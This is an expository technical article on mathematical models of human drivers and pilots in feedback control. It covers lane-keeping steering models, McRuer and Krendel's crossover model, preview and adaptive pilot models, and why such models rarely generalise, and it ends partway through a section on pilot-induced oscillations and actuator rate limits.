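# Models of human operators in control systems, and why they rarely generalise

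## Why engineers model the operator, and what it means for a model to generalise

In control engineering, a human model is a mathematical or computational description that predicts what a person will do. Engineers use such models to design, run and certify machines that people fly, drive, supervise or share space with. The person who controls or supervises the machine is the operator, and the vehicle or device under control is the controlled element. Human models range from a single equation with two constants to large neural networks. Many predict well for the people and tasks their data came from but badly for other people and tasks. By the time a prediction fails, a designer may have built a flight control system or a braking rule around it.

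### A driver, a lane and a delay

A driver is keeping a car in its lane with the help of a steering assistance system. The driver looks a little ahead, notices that the car is pointing too far left, and turns the wheel to the right. The car responds, the view through the windscreen changes, and the driver corrects again. Engineers call this feedback, because the result of each action becomes the input to the next. The assistance system forms a second feedback loop around the same steering wheel, in which a sensor measures the car's position in the lane and a motor adds torque to the driver's.

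In *A Unifying Theory of Driver Perception and Steering Control*, Van der El, Pool and colleagues (2019) measured the human half of this loop, without any assistance. Eight TU Delft students and staff followed the centreline of a simulated road at 50 km/h while artificial side winds disturbed the car. The bends and the gusts contained different frequencies, so the researchers could separate the steering responses to each. They concluded that drivers respond to a single angle, between the car's heading and an "aim point" on the road between a quarter and three quarters of a second ahead. The driver turns the wheel in proportion to that angle and to how fast it is changing, after a delay of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

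Gain is the size of the response relative to the input. On average, these drivers turned the wheel about 2 degrees for each degree of error. The car also has a gain, which in this simulator was 1.33 degrees per second of heading change for each degree of wheel. A transfer function combines gain and delay. For a weave of any given frequency, it gives the ratio of the output's size to the input's and how far the output lags behind.

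A stripped-down version of the loop, with only the gain and the delay in it, shows why the lag matters. Multiplying 2 by 1.33 gives 2.66, and in this simple loop that is also the crossover frequency, 2.66 radians per second, or one weave every 2.4 seconds. At the crossover frequency the gain around the whole loop equals one, so a wobble comes back exactly as large as it set out. If it also comes back half a cycle late (180 degrees), each correction pushes the car the way it is already going, and the wobble sustains itself. How close is the driver to that point? The car contributes 90 degrees of lag, because its heading goes on changing for as long as the wheel is off centre. A delay of 0.35 seconds contributes another 53. That leaves 37 degrees, and this remainder is the phase margin. It amounts to about a quarter of a second of extra delay before the car begins to weave from side to side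 without stopping. (Real drivers also respond to their position in the lane, which uses up some of the margin, and to the rate of change of the angle, which gives some back.)

Mastinu, Previati and colleagues, in *How Drivers Lose Control of the Car*, found self-sustaining oscillations of this kind in a driving simulator and reproduced the results on a test track. After a suitable disturbance, a driver's steering could make the car unstable, mainly because the steering was delayed. Lecture slides from the same research programme, Politecnico di Milano's *stability and limit cycles* (2026), state more generally that every car with a human driver has a critical speed at which steady driving turns into oscillation. This includes understeering cars, which run wide in a bend, even though they are stable at any speed when nobody moves the wheel. An engineer who analyses such a car without its driver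 will therefore miss the problem.

Designers of steering assistance have a further reason to model the driver, because the driver and the assistance share one wheel and can work against each other. *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020) models the driver's torque as a weighted sum of two visual angles, one to a near point on the road and one to a far point. The weights represent the driver's style and come from real-time data. The designers combine this equation with the car's equations, then choose the assistance torque for the driver and car together.

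### Three uses, and the price of an error in each

Errors in a human model do the least harm when the model is used during design, before anyone operates the machine. *APECS* (2025) describes a way to tune a control system offline against a "virtual operator", software that controls the machine roughly as a person would. If the virtual operator is wrong, the first trials with real people should reveal it. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, give the example of a household robot whose designers misjudged how people make way for each other in a corridor. The mistake irritates some test participants and leads to another round of design. The harm stays this small only if the trials include the situations in which the model is wrong, which is easy to arrange for corridor encounters but hard for engine failures.

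Other models work inside the machine while it runs. The robot or car uses them to predict what the person is about to do, or to infer something it cannot measure, such as where the person is looking, and then acts on the estimate. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes such a model of a person in a human cyber-physical system (HCPS) as the automation's "working hypothesis about human responses". An error in the model affects a person within seconds. Markkula and Dogar distinguish the behaviour people prefer from the behaviour they are capable of. A robot with a slightly wrong model annoys its human partner by forcing them out of the preferred range, while an automated car with a wrong model can require a reaction that no human can produce.

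In their example, an automated car predicts the car in front using a model of a driver who never brakes late or too hard. The model matches ordinary driving very well, but it causes the automated car to follow too closely.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, report that engineers rarely check a model of this sort carefully before giving it control of a vehicle. Developers usually demonstrate the whole controller in a simple simulation without testing the driver model inside it against natural driving. When the three researchers rebuilt one such model, which infers drivers' goals from their behaviour, its moment-to-moment control of the car did not match that of human drivers.

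Finally, a manufacturer may use a human model to show a regulator that the whole system is safe. The model can stand in for other road users in large simulated tests, or provide the standard for judging the system. For example, United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a performance model of an attentive human driver. Errors at this stage last longest, because once the regulator has accepted the argument, the manufacturer sells the machine with the same mistake in every copy.

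A mathematical proof of stability applies only to the driver as modelled. Gulisano and Gabiccini (2025), in *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming*, calculated a set of disturbances from which a car at 90 km/h and its driver are certain to return to a straight path. Their method guarantees this by finding an energy-like function of seven quantities, including the car's sideways speed, rate of turn and steering angle, that decreases along every path starting inside the set. They intend the method for a safety monitor in the car, but a safety case on paper would take the same form. Their modelled driver reacts after 0.2 seconds, whereas Van der El and colleagues measured 0.3 to 0.4. The two delays belong to different equations and aren't interchangeable, but a slower driver would probably have a smaller safe region, and the proof doesn't show how much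 smaller. Gulisano and Gabiccini describe driver models of this kind as "certainly not exact", though consistent with experiments.

### Where the person stands in the loop

What a model has to predict depends on the person's role. Samad names four roles in *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, and the IEEE Control Systems Society uses the same scheme in its Road Map 2030, *Control for Societal-scale Challenges* (edited by Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas, 2023).

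In the human-in-the-plant arrangement, the person is part of the process under control, which engineers call the "plant". When an insulin pump regulates a patient's blood sugar, for example, the model must predict how the patient responds to the pump. In the human-in-the-controller arrangement, the person does the controlling, as a pilot does in manual flight, so the model must predict the person's corrections. In human–machine control symbiosis, the person and the automation control together, and each responds to the other. In the humans-in-multiagent-loops arrangement, people are some of many agents. An automated car in city traffic, for example, meets dozens of drivers and has a few seconds of data on each.

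Roles change quickly. The driver in the lane-keeping example is in symbiosis with the assistance and becomes the sole controller after switching it off. In both cases, the driver is also one of many road users around every automated car nearby. A model that suits one role may not include the quantities that matter in another.

The Road Map's section on computational human models describes the central difficulty as a trade-off between generalisability and specificity. A model fitted to one operator may be useless for the next, but a model general enough to cover every operator does not predict any individual very well. Annaswamy and colleagues give several reasons why engineers cannot easily build a model that does both.

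Engineers have no first-principles model of a person. They can derive a car's motion from its mass, dimensions and tyres, even before the car is built, but no comparable laws predict a driver's next action, so they must rely on data. Data on people are sparse, because each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time. People also differ, so pooling their data produces an average that may describe no one. Panic, confusion and falling asleep are even harder to model, because they hardly appear in the records, yet they are what a safety engineer most needs to predict. People also adapt to automation. A driver who receives a new assistance system starts to drive differently, and the old data no longer describe how that driver behaves.

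These problems were known decades before 2023, when a working group of the US National Research Council described much the same ones in the National Academies' *Issues and Research Recommendations*. It found that developers had validated most models only on single tasks, and had largely ignored differences between people in favour of averages for "the ideal, fully trained operator". The models also left context implicit, meaning anything besides the immediate signal that changes behaviour, such as fatigue, instructions or the previous task. *Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, 2013) still listed deriving human models among the field's three main challenges, and ranked fitting those models into the formal methods of feedback control as the most important of the three. The research centre Digital Futures, in its summary of the Road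 Map, again lists human models fit for online prediction and control among the important challenges. That the same problems have lasted so long suggests that more effort of the same kind will not be enough.

### Four ways to leave the data behind

A model generalises if it predicts correctly for people, tasks, conditions or automation other than those its makers fitted it to. It can generalise in one of these ways but not the others, for example by predicting correctly for new people but not for new tasks.

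The lane-keeping model is a good test case because it fits so well, accounting for well over 90% of the variance in steering for all eight of van der El's drivers. That figure is for each driver's steering averaged over five runs, which removes much of the irregularity of any single run, and the same runs supplied the parameters. It doesn't show how well the model would fit a ninth driver. We can therefore take one driver from the stripped-down loop, with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.35 seconds at 50 km/h, hold those numbers fixed, and change one thing at a time.

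The first test of generalisation is whether a model fitted to one person holds for another. Even among the same eight motivated volunteers from one university, delays ranged from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. At the same gain, the quicker driver has a phase margin of 44 degrees and the slower one 29, so an assistance system that uses up 35 degrees would work for the quicker driver but make the slower one weave. *Straight running* (2019) compares a professional driver with a novice in a simulator and finds the same type of oscillation in both, though the professional could control the car through larger oscillations. This suggests, from only two people, that the model's form generalises better than its parameter values.

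A new task can defeat the model even when the driver stays the same. Van der El's drivers steered on straight roads as well as winding ones, and their parameters moved. On the straight they anticipated more, relied less on heading, and seemed to look at a point only 0.25 to 0.55 seconds ahead, against 0.5 to 0.75 on bends. In a simulation with the other winding-road values held fixed, the researchers found that the car became unstable once the aim point came closer than about 0.3 seconds. Yet the lowest estimate for a real driver on a straight road is below that, and the car stayed on the road. The likely explanation is that the driver changed the other parameters too. (The straight-road estimates assume that drivers use an aim point there at all, which the data could not confirm.)

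A lane change is a worse case, because the lane-keeping model treats every departure from the lane as an error that the driver wants to remove, even when the driver is leaving the lane on purpose to overtake. No choice of gain or delay will fix this, because the form of the model is wrong, a fault engineers call misspecification. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes an example from a driving simulator. With the assistance fixed on the original lane, the driver had to keep applying torque against the motor throughout a double lane change. Designers can't easily remove the motor's pull, because it has some value as a warning when the car drifts by accident.

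If conditions change and the speed doubles to 100 km/h, the same turn of the wheel swings the car round roughly twice as fast, the crossover frequency doubles, and the 0.35-second delay adds 107 degrees of lag instead of 53. The total lag is then 197 degrees, so the model, with its parameters unchanged, predicts that this driver cannot keep a car straight on a motorway. Real drivers can, because they turn the wheel less. Here the model is too pessimistic, but a model can also be too optimistic under new conditions. The driver model in *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* rests on data from a real car on an empty track, where the experimenters simulated distraction by blocking the driver's view. The paper says it is unclear how well the results carry over to real traffic, where drivers choose for themselves when to look away.

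New automation is the most awkward direction of the four, because the engineer who uses the model also changes the situation it describes. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* reports an experiment that compared two steering settings, one twice as sensitive as the other. In curves, the average wheel angle fell from 28 degrees to 14 with the more sensitive steering, as it had to for the car to follow the same road. On straight sections, where drivers make only small corrections, it fell only from 0.41 to 0.30 degrees. That looks like incomplete adaptation, though angles so small are hard to interpret. Gulisano and Gabiccini's model has a similar dependence on the vehicle. Its main steering gain is 0.025 for one car and 0.010 for another. Because each fitted value reflects the car as well as the driver, neither can be reused on its own to model a driver in a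 third car.

A subtler problem arises when assistance works well, because it holds the car so near the centre of the lane that the driver has almost no error to correct. The model then predicts almost no torque from an attentive driver, and a driver who has stopped watching produces almost none either. The model would therefore fit the inattentive driver's data very well but be useless for predicting what that driver would do in the next emergency. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* argues more broadly that mainstream driver models have fixed parameters and suit only manual driving, not the moment when a person takes over from automation. It was written to promote a replacement, but its description fits the lane-keeping model above.

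Some models do generalise across tasks. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* uses a single principle, that drivers hold a desired speed while they keep the risk they perceive below a personal threshold. It applies this principle in simulation to curves, narrow lanes, parked cars, overtaking and several other situations. However, the model still needs a new threshold for each driver.

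The National Research Council's group sorted a model's parameters into those the hardware fixes, those that stay constant in the person, those that change according to a known rule, and those the modeller adjusts afterwards to fit the data. Fixing the gain at 2 treated it as constant in the person, but drivers' gain changed on the motorway. A rule for how drivers lower their gain as the car becomes more responsive would have correctly predicted their behaviour on the motorway from data taken at 50 km/h. Aircraft engineers found such a rule for pilots, the crossover model, which predicts how a pilot's gain changes with the aircraft.

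## The crossover model: a pilot described by a gain and a delay

In 1930 Crowley and Skan wrote that a mathematical analysis of an aeroplane with a pilot at the controls was almost impossible, because a pilot who followed one control law in one machine would follow a different law in the next. McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote this objection in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* and go a long way towards answering it. Pilots do change their behaviour from one aircraft to another, but in a way that keeps the combined behaviour of pilot and aircraft almost the same. Near the crossover frequency, a gain and a delay describe this combined behaviour well. Engineers call this description the crossover model.

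### Measuring a pilot

In the experiments behind the model, the operator watches a dot on a screen and moves a stick to keep the dot on a fixed line. The stick drives a simulated vehicle. A computer generates a wandering target signal, subtracts the vehicle's output from it, and displays only the difference, which is the error. Engineers call this compensatory tracking, because the operator can only compensate for errors that have already appeared. When the dot drifts left, the operator cannot tell whether the target moved or an earlier correction went too far.

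The target signal is usually a sum of sine waves (ten in one version) that looks random. The operator can't predict it, but the experimenter knows which frequencies it contains. At each one, the experimenter compares the size and timing of the stick movement with those of the error. The result is a describing function, the transfer function of the linear device that best imitates the operator in that task. The stick also moves at frequencies that the target doesn't contain. A linear device with fixed properties would not do this, so the describing function can't account for it. Engineers call the leftover movement the remnant.

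A quasi-linear model consists of a describing function plus a remnant. The electrical engineer Arnold Tustin developed the idea in wartime England to describe how gunners aimed a power-driven gun. A model of this kind holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. If the vehicle or the target signal changes, the experimenter has to measure again, unless some rule relates the new describing function to the old one.

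The operator's transfer function is also easy to mismeasure, because the operator and vehicle form a closed loop and part of the error comes from the operator's own earlier movements. If the remnant is much larger than the response to the target, the obvious calculation of the operator's transfer function gives minus the inverse of the vehicle's, and an experimenter who doesn't notice will report the vehicle's properties as the operator's.

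McRuer and Krendel infer that the remnant comes from random fluctuations in the operator's gain or delay, and they regard most of this variation as irreducible. Their evidence is that the remnant's spectrum is smooth. An operator who sampled the screen at regular intervals, or behaved in a strongly nonlinear way, would produce sharp peaks at particular frequencies. In *Manual Control Cybernetics*, a review of the field, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) note that modellers usually leave the remnant out. A model without it gives the operator's average response, which can differ from what the operator does in any particular second.

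### One rule for three kinds of vehicle

Three simple controlled elements show the rule most clearly.

| Controlled element | What the stick sets | Example | What the operator responds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | Position | Aircraft attitude with an attitude-command system | The accumulated error |
| Integrator | Rate of change | Heading of a car at low to moderate speed | The error itself |
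| Double integrator | Acceleration | Attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | How fast the error is changing |

McRuer and Krendel found these responses by overlaying recordings of the stick and the error. With an integrator, the stick trace was a scaled copy of the error trace, delayed by a fraction of a second. With a gain, the stick trace looked little like the error trace but closely followed the error's running total. With a double integrator, the operator responded to the error's rate of change. Engineers call this lead, because the operator anticipates where the error is heading.

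In every case, the operator and vehicle together amount to a single integration and a delay. If P is the operator's transfer function and V is the vehicle's, the crossover model is:

P(jω) × V(jω) ≈ (ωc / jω) × e^(−jωτ)

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, j is the square root of minus one, ωc is the crossover frequency and τ is the effective time delay, which stands for all the lags between seeing an error and acting on it. The term ωc/jω is the integration. Its size, ωc/ω, equals one at the crossover frequency, and it adds a lag of 90 degrees. The exponential term is the delay, which leaves the size unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ radians, which grows with frequency.

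With this shape, the gain around the loop is high below the crossover frequency, so the vehicle follows slow movements of the target closely. Above that frequency the gain is low, so corrections that arrive too late to help are too weak to do much harm. A single integration contributes 90 of the 180 degrees of lag at which the loop becomes unstable. A double integrator contributes all 180 by itself, so an operator who moved the stick in proportion to the error would lose control at any gain.

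Supplying lead takes time, however. For a target containing frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second, McRuer and Krendel give a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and an effective delay of 0.18 seconds for the integrator, compared with 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds for the double integrator. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) later fitted curves to published data of this kind, and their curve for a pure gain gives a crossover frequency of about 5.5 radians per second at the same target bandwidth.

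The delay depends on the vehicle, the target's speed and the stick. For very slow targets, it ranges from about 0.3 seconds, when the operator only has to accumulate the error, to about 0.8 seconds, when the operator has to respond to the error's acceleration. A faster target shortens the delay, mainly because the operator's muscles tense. A stick without a centring spring adds about 0.1 seconds.

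### An extra fifth of a second

Suppose a pilot and aircraft together have a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and an effective delay of 0.3 seconds. The integration contributes 90 degrees of lag, and the delay contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, or 52 degrees. That leaves a phase margin of 38 degrees.

Now the manufacturer adds a filter and a slower actuator, which together delay the aircraft's response by another 0.2 seconds. If the pilot flies as before, the delay contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees, and the margin falls to 4 degrees. The loop is still barely stable, but every gust sets off an oscillation that dies away slowly. Another 0.024 seconds of delay would sustain the oscillation indefinitely, which is one way for a pilot-induced oscillation to start.

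The pilot can restore the margin by correcting more gently. At a crossover frequency of 1.8 radians per second, the delay contributes 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 radians, as it did at the beginning, and the margin is 38 degrees again.

Slowing down makes the pilot less accurate. For slow targets, McRuer and Krendel derive a "1/3 Law", which states that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the target's mean square, is one third of the squared ratio of target bandwidth to crossover frequency. For a target with a bandwidth of 0.5 radians per second, the typical error rose from about 10% of the target's movement to 16% when the pilot slowed down.

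The model predicts the direction of this change. In McRuer and Krendel's adjustment rules, the crossover frequency falls as the total delay, including delay in the vehicle, rises. But the rules don't predict how long the pilot takes to adjust, and until then the phase margin is 4 degrees.

Pilots also lower their gain when the target moves too fast. Once the bandwidth of the target's motion approaches about 80% of the crossover frequency, tight control starts to produce larger errors than doing nothing would. The lower gain brings the crossover frequency well below its usual value.

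### Why the rule carries over to new vehicles

McRuer and Krendel's rules include the adjustment that the fixed-gain driver model lacked on the motorway. If the vehicle's gain changes, the operator's gain changes to offset it, so the crossover frequency stays the same. When the car's speed doubles to 100 km/h, the driver's gain should therefore drop from 2 to 1.

The same reasoning works when the vehicle's form changes as well as its gain. To predict how a pilot will fly a new aircraft, an engineer divides the right-hand side of the crossover equation by the aircraft's transfer function and estimates the delay from how much lead the result requires.

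The same slope near crossover appears in most of the nearly twenty experimental programmes that McRuer and Krendel list, whose operators used handwheels, rudder pedals, a pencil-like stylus and the spade grip of a simulated tank turret. Where two laboratories report different results for the same vehicle, the target signal or the type of stick usually explains the difference. I know of no model of manual control that generalises better. It works because pilots adapt to the vehicle in a way that keeps the combination of pilot and vehicle constant.

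In a sense, the equation describes good feedback control in general, and it applies to people only because they become good controllers with practice. Any well-designed controller with a delay would produce a similar loop. The model therefore predicts how operators behave once they have had time to adapt, provided they want to keep the error small.

The crossover model also holds only near the crossover frequency, and it fits the size of the response better than the lag. For a wider range of frequencies, McRuer and Krendel use the precision model, which multiplies a gain, an adjustable lead and lag, a pure delay, a correction for very slow movements, and a description of the arm and its muscles. Mulder and colleagues' version has nine parameters, compared with the crossover model's two, though recent users often drop several of them.

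### Whom the measurements describe

McRuer and Krendel's numbers come from pilots and practised simulator operators, all of them men, who were highly motivated and gave the task their full attention. The experimenters avoided hostile or disruptive surroundings. The results therefore represent about the best performance that a designer can expect. McRuer and Krendel sort the things that alter an operator's behaviour into four groups:

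- Task variables include the target signal, disturbances, the display, the stick and the vehicle.
- Environmental variables include vibration, temperature, acceleration and lighting.
- Procedural variables include instructions, the training schedule and the order of trials.
- Operator-centred variables include skill, motivation, fatigue and physical condition.

The adjustment rules cover the task variables. The other groups of variables had no comparable rules, only scattered findings, for example that training raises the gain and shortens the delay.

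One way to study these other influences is the "critical task", in which the operator balances an unstable vehicle while the experimenter makes it steadily more unstable. Close to the limit, the operator has almost no freedom in how to respond, so the level of instability at which control fails measures the effective delay. Researchers used the task to study heat, noise, alcohol, fatigue and enforced bed rest. It shows how much the delay changes under stress, but not whether a stressed pilot in an ordinary aircraft still follows the crossover model.

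McRuer and Krendel end by listing nine shortcomings. Constant parameters cannot describe what a pilot does over periods shorter than about five to ten seconds. Nobody knew exactly which cues pilots use when they look out of the window, or how they decide to switch to another way of controlling when the vehicle changes abruptly. The other shortcomings concern the variables that have no rules, eye scanning, links between control axes, pilots' ratings of aircraft, the relation of workload to skill, and how long pilots act without feedback. McRuer and Krendel also assume that the vehicle's properties stay constant, which they consider true of the "overwhelming majority of non-emergency conditions". This leaves out emergencies in which those properties change, a large exclusion for a safety engineer.

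Even so, they saw no critical research questions left for most practical uses of the model. Four decades later, Mulder and colleagues took nearly the opposite view. They argue that the established models cover well-trained operators in steady conditions, with no preview of what is coming and no learning, and that this makes compensatory tracking "the exception in manual control, and not the rule".

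Two experiments in their review support them. In one, 24 beginners learned a tracking task in a simulator, and their gain and lead were still changing after 75 runs. One group did its first 100 runs without simulator motion. When the experimenters turned the motion on, they adapted again over the following runs, so their earlier practice had not fully prepared them.

In the other experiment, seven pilots performed the same roll-control task in a real aircraft and in a simulator. Their gain was lower in the aircraft, even when compared with the simulator setting that reproduced the roll motion at full size. The review suggests that something other than motion quality, perhaps the environment, may be responsible.

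### When the operator knows what is coming

Krendel and McRuer proposed in 1960 that skilled operators go beyond compensatory tracking. Their scheme, the successive organisation of perception, has three stages: compensatory, pursuit and precognitive.

In pursuit control, the operator uses the target's movement as well as the error. Ideally, the operator applies the inverse of the vehicle's transfer function to the target's movement, so that the vehicle follows the target without an error having to develop first. This feedforward doesn't depend on the vehicle's output, so it improves tracking without reducing the phase margin.

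Operators may not use the target even when the screen shows it. In the data that McRuer and Krendel collected, a pursuit display clearly helped when the controlled element was a gain and the target moved at 1 to 10 radians per second, but it made little difference when the controlled element was an integrator.

In precognitive control, the operator knows the pattern well enough to produce it from memory. McRuer and Krendel show a recording in which an operator kept generating a sine wave after the display went dark. The wave had the right shape but drifted out of phase. Their everyday example is a driver overtaking in one practised movement, which works as long as the other car does nothing unexpected. Mulder and colleagues accept that there is much indirect evidence for this stage but consider most of it weak, because well-adapted feedback could explain some of the same results.

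A later experiment in their review shows why predictability matters for modelling. Participants tracked pairs of signals made of two, three or four sine waves. One signal in each pair had harmonically related frequencies, which made its pattern easier to pick up. A linear model predicted equal performance on both, but people did better on the harmonic signals, where their estimated feedforward gain was higher and the feedforward delay was close to zero. The model missed this difference because it had no variable for what the operators could learn about the signal.

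Drivers and pilots also have the advantage of usually seeing some of the path ahead. The Delft researchers used experiments with one second of preview to build a model in which the operator responds mainly to a point on the target 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead. An optional response to a nearer point, 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead, helps with fast movements. The main response becomes the compensatory precision model again if the preview and smoothing are set to zero and the operator gives the target full weight.

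Encouragingly, the preview model includes the older crossover model as a special case. But in 2017 it still lacked a full set of adjustment rules like those that made the crossover model useful for new vehicles. Without them, an engineer can fit the preview model to one operator but can't reliably use it to predict how the next operator will behave.

Operators can also move back down the stages. Mulder and colleagues list stress as one reason people return to compensatory control even when more information is visible. The crossover model's form might therefore suit a frightened pilot better than a relaxed one, although its usual parameter values come from calm operators in steady conditions.

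### A pilot who minimises a cost

The optimal control model, which Kleinman, Baron and Levison published in 1970, starts from what a pilot ought to do. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) describes such an operator, who perceives several displayed quantities and chooses control movements that minimise a cost function. This function might combine tracking error with the effort of moving the stick. The modeller must also allow for human limits, such as delay and imprecise perception.

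The approach is attractive because one principle covers many tasks. An engineer who adds a display or a second control can recalculate the best response without a new rule about how pilots behave. Mulder and colleagues concede that the approach may be more general and is intellectually appealing. But they object, citing a 1978 Delft dissertation by Kok and Van Wijk, that it has too many parameters for experiments to validate.

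Suppose a pilot responds weakly to small errors. The modeller can reproduce this by assuming either that the pilot sees the display poorly or that the pilot strongly prefers to avoid effort. If both versions fit the tracking data, the modeller can't tell from the data which is right. But they predict different behaviour in an aircraft with a sharper display, where only the pilot with poor perception would improve.

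The objection is serious for anyone who wants to generalise, and it applies to more than optimal control. In pursuit tracking, the error is the target minus the vehicle's output, so experimenters cannot separate an operator's responses to the target, the output and the error. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own research, and say much the same about detailed models of the muscles.

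### Pilots who adapt while the vehicle changes

A fixed model can describe a pilot before a failure and, with new parameters, after the pilot has adapted to it, but not during the dangerous period in between. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental issues in manual control cybernetics*, proposed moving to models whose parameters vary during a run, and their 2017 review includes an early attempt at this.

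In that experiment, the vehicle behaved roughly like an integrator at first, then changed at around 40 seconds into something close to a double integrator. The crossover model predicts that the operator should respond to this change by relying less on the error and more on its rate of change. Estimates from three runs showed this shift, but it came later than in the theoretical best response, and the operator's parameters also drifted while the vehicle wasn't changing. Three runs are too few to estimate how late a typical pilot would be.

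Tohidi and Yildiz built a pilot model that adjusts its own gains to keep the vehicle's output close to what a loop obeying the crossover model would produce. They prove that their pilot model settles if the delay is short enough.

They tested it on eleven students, who tracked an unpredictable signal with a joystick. In the case they describe most fully, the vehicle's gain and response changed by half after 70 seconds. Tohidi and Yildiz assume a crossover frequency of 4.5 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds. With those values, an operator who kept the old response would end up with a crossover frequency of about 6.8 radians per second. The delay alone would then contribute 117 degrees of lag, and the loop would be unstable.

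The statistical test is much less demanding. Tohidi and Yildiz averaged the difference between the model's vehicle output and each student's over the whole run, and found an average close to zero. But positive and negative differences cancel. The target was a sum of sine waves that averages about zero, so a model that produced no joystick movement would probably have come close to passing. Their plots are better evidence, since the model's output nearly always stayed between the highest and lowest of the eleven students' outputs, though this is partly because the model and the students were all following the same target. Comparing joystick movements in the seconds after the change would have tested the adaptation more directly.

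Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, take on a harder problem, in which the aircraft's controller adapts as well, so pilot and controller are each adjusting to something that keeps changing. They note that several flight tests have shown pilots and adaptive controllers interacting badly. They prove that the errors stay bounded if the pilot's delay is below some limit. The proof assumes a well-trained pilot who knows the normal aircraft and again aims at the crossover model, so it covers a pilot who is surprised by the aircraft but not one who is confused about what to do.

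Researchers still fit pilot models with constant parameters. Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, fitted a single six-parameter model to six simulator runs in which the pilot flew a quadcopter drone to a marker 10 or 20 metres away and stopped there. They chose the parameters to reproduce the drone's movement, whereas earlier work had reproduced the joystick's. This change is sensible because, in their example, a model fitted to the joystick never brought the vehicle to its goal. However, they used all six runs to fit the model, so they had none left to test it on.

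Their motivating example is the height–velocity diagram, which shows the heights and speeds at which a helicopter pilot could not land safely after an engine failure. The size of the unsafe region depends on how quickly the pilot reacts. The pilot has seconds to recognise the failure and change to a different way of flying. Six 15-second flights to a marker contain no data on how long that takes.

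## Oscillations between pilot and aircraft, and the loss of Flight 587

A pilot-induced oscillation is an unwanted oscillation sustained by a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response to them. In one of the best recorded cases, on 26 January 1960, a T-38 jet trainer began to pitch slightly up and down at high speed while its pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pitching came from the interaction between the aircraft and its stability augmentation system, which automatically damps unwanted motion. The pilot switched the system off and took over to stop the pitching. Within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and the swings grew to 8 g, close to the airframe's limit. They ended when the pilot stopped trying to control the aircraft.

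This recording opens the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study that NASA requested after a run of similar events in new aircraft. The committee preferred the term "aircraft–pilot coupling" to "pilot-induced oscillation" because the older term implies that the pilot is to blame. It believed that most severe events came from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, especially in its flight control system. The older term also leaves out events in which the aircraft departs from the pilot's intended path without oscillating.

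### How a stable pilot and a stable aircraft oscillate together

An aircraft can start to oscillate the way a car weaves in its lane. Suppose the nose is too high and the pilot pushes the stick forward. If the lags in the loop add up to half a cycle, the push takes effect when the nose is already too low, and the pull that follows takes effect when it is already too high. If the gain around the loop is more than one, each swing is larger than the last.

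The pilot and aircraft can oscillate together even when neither is unstable. Left alone, the aircraft would settle, and the pilot is only correcting errors, as pilots learn to do. The loop oscillates only when the pilot's gain is high. Most flying doesn't require high gain, because pilots carry out most manoeuvres as single practised movements. Landing, close formation flying and refuelling in the air are exceptions, but even these usually go well unless something triggers an oscillation, such as a gust, a failure or a change in the control system that makes the aircraft respond differently from what the pilot expects.

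Letting go of the stick stopped the oscillation in the T-38, but a pilot a few metres above a runway may not be able to let go.

### A lag that appears only in large, fast movements

On most modern jets, hydraulic actuators move the control surfaces, and each actuator has a top speed, called its rate limit. Suppose a tailplane can turn at up to 60 degrees per second, and the command to it oscillates at 4.2 radians per second, or one cycle every 1.5 seconds. The greatest speed of a sine wave is its amplitude times its frequency in radians per second, so if the command swings 10 degrees each way, the tailplane has to move at up to 10 × 4.2 = 42 degrees per second, which is within its limit. If the command swings more than about 14 degrees each way, the required speed exceeds 60 degrees per second and the tailplane can't keep up.

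When the command swings 30 degrees each way, it moves at up to 126 degrees per second. The tail now always moves at full speed, and reverses only when the returning command reaches its position. It covers about 22 degrees in a quarter of a cycle, so it swings 22 degrees each way instead of 30. The lag φ satisfies 30 × cos φ = 22, which gives about 42 degrees, equivalent to 0.17 seconds of extra delay. An ideal actuator adds none of this lag when the command swings only 10 degrees.

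A lag of 42 degrees is more than the whole phase margin in the earlier example of the crossover model. But the rate limit also makes the tail move less than commanded, and this lower gain removes some of the danger of instability. When the National Research Council combined the crossover model with a model of the rate limit, the loop suddenly became unstable, but only if the pilot was already controlling so tightly that the phase margin was below 20 degrees.

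A pilot in this position can easily make things worse. The extra lag makes the error larger, and the pilot responds with a larger movement, which adds more lag. In some older aircraft the controls stiffened when the actuator could go no faster, which warned the pilot. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, which sends the pilot's commands to the actuators electrically, the pilot may not feel any such stiffening.

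Test pilots call the result a cliff, because the aircraft handles well right up to the edge. The US Navy found one while testing a backup control module for the F-14 fighter. The module cut the maximum rate at which the tail surfaces could move from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team knew that rate limiting was a risk, so they approached a tanker aircraft in small steps, checking the handling at each distance. The F-14 still handled well about 5 feet (1.5 metres) from the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. When its probe touched the basket, the F-14 pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees.

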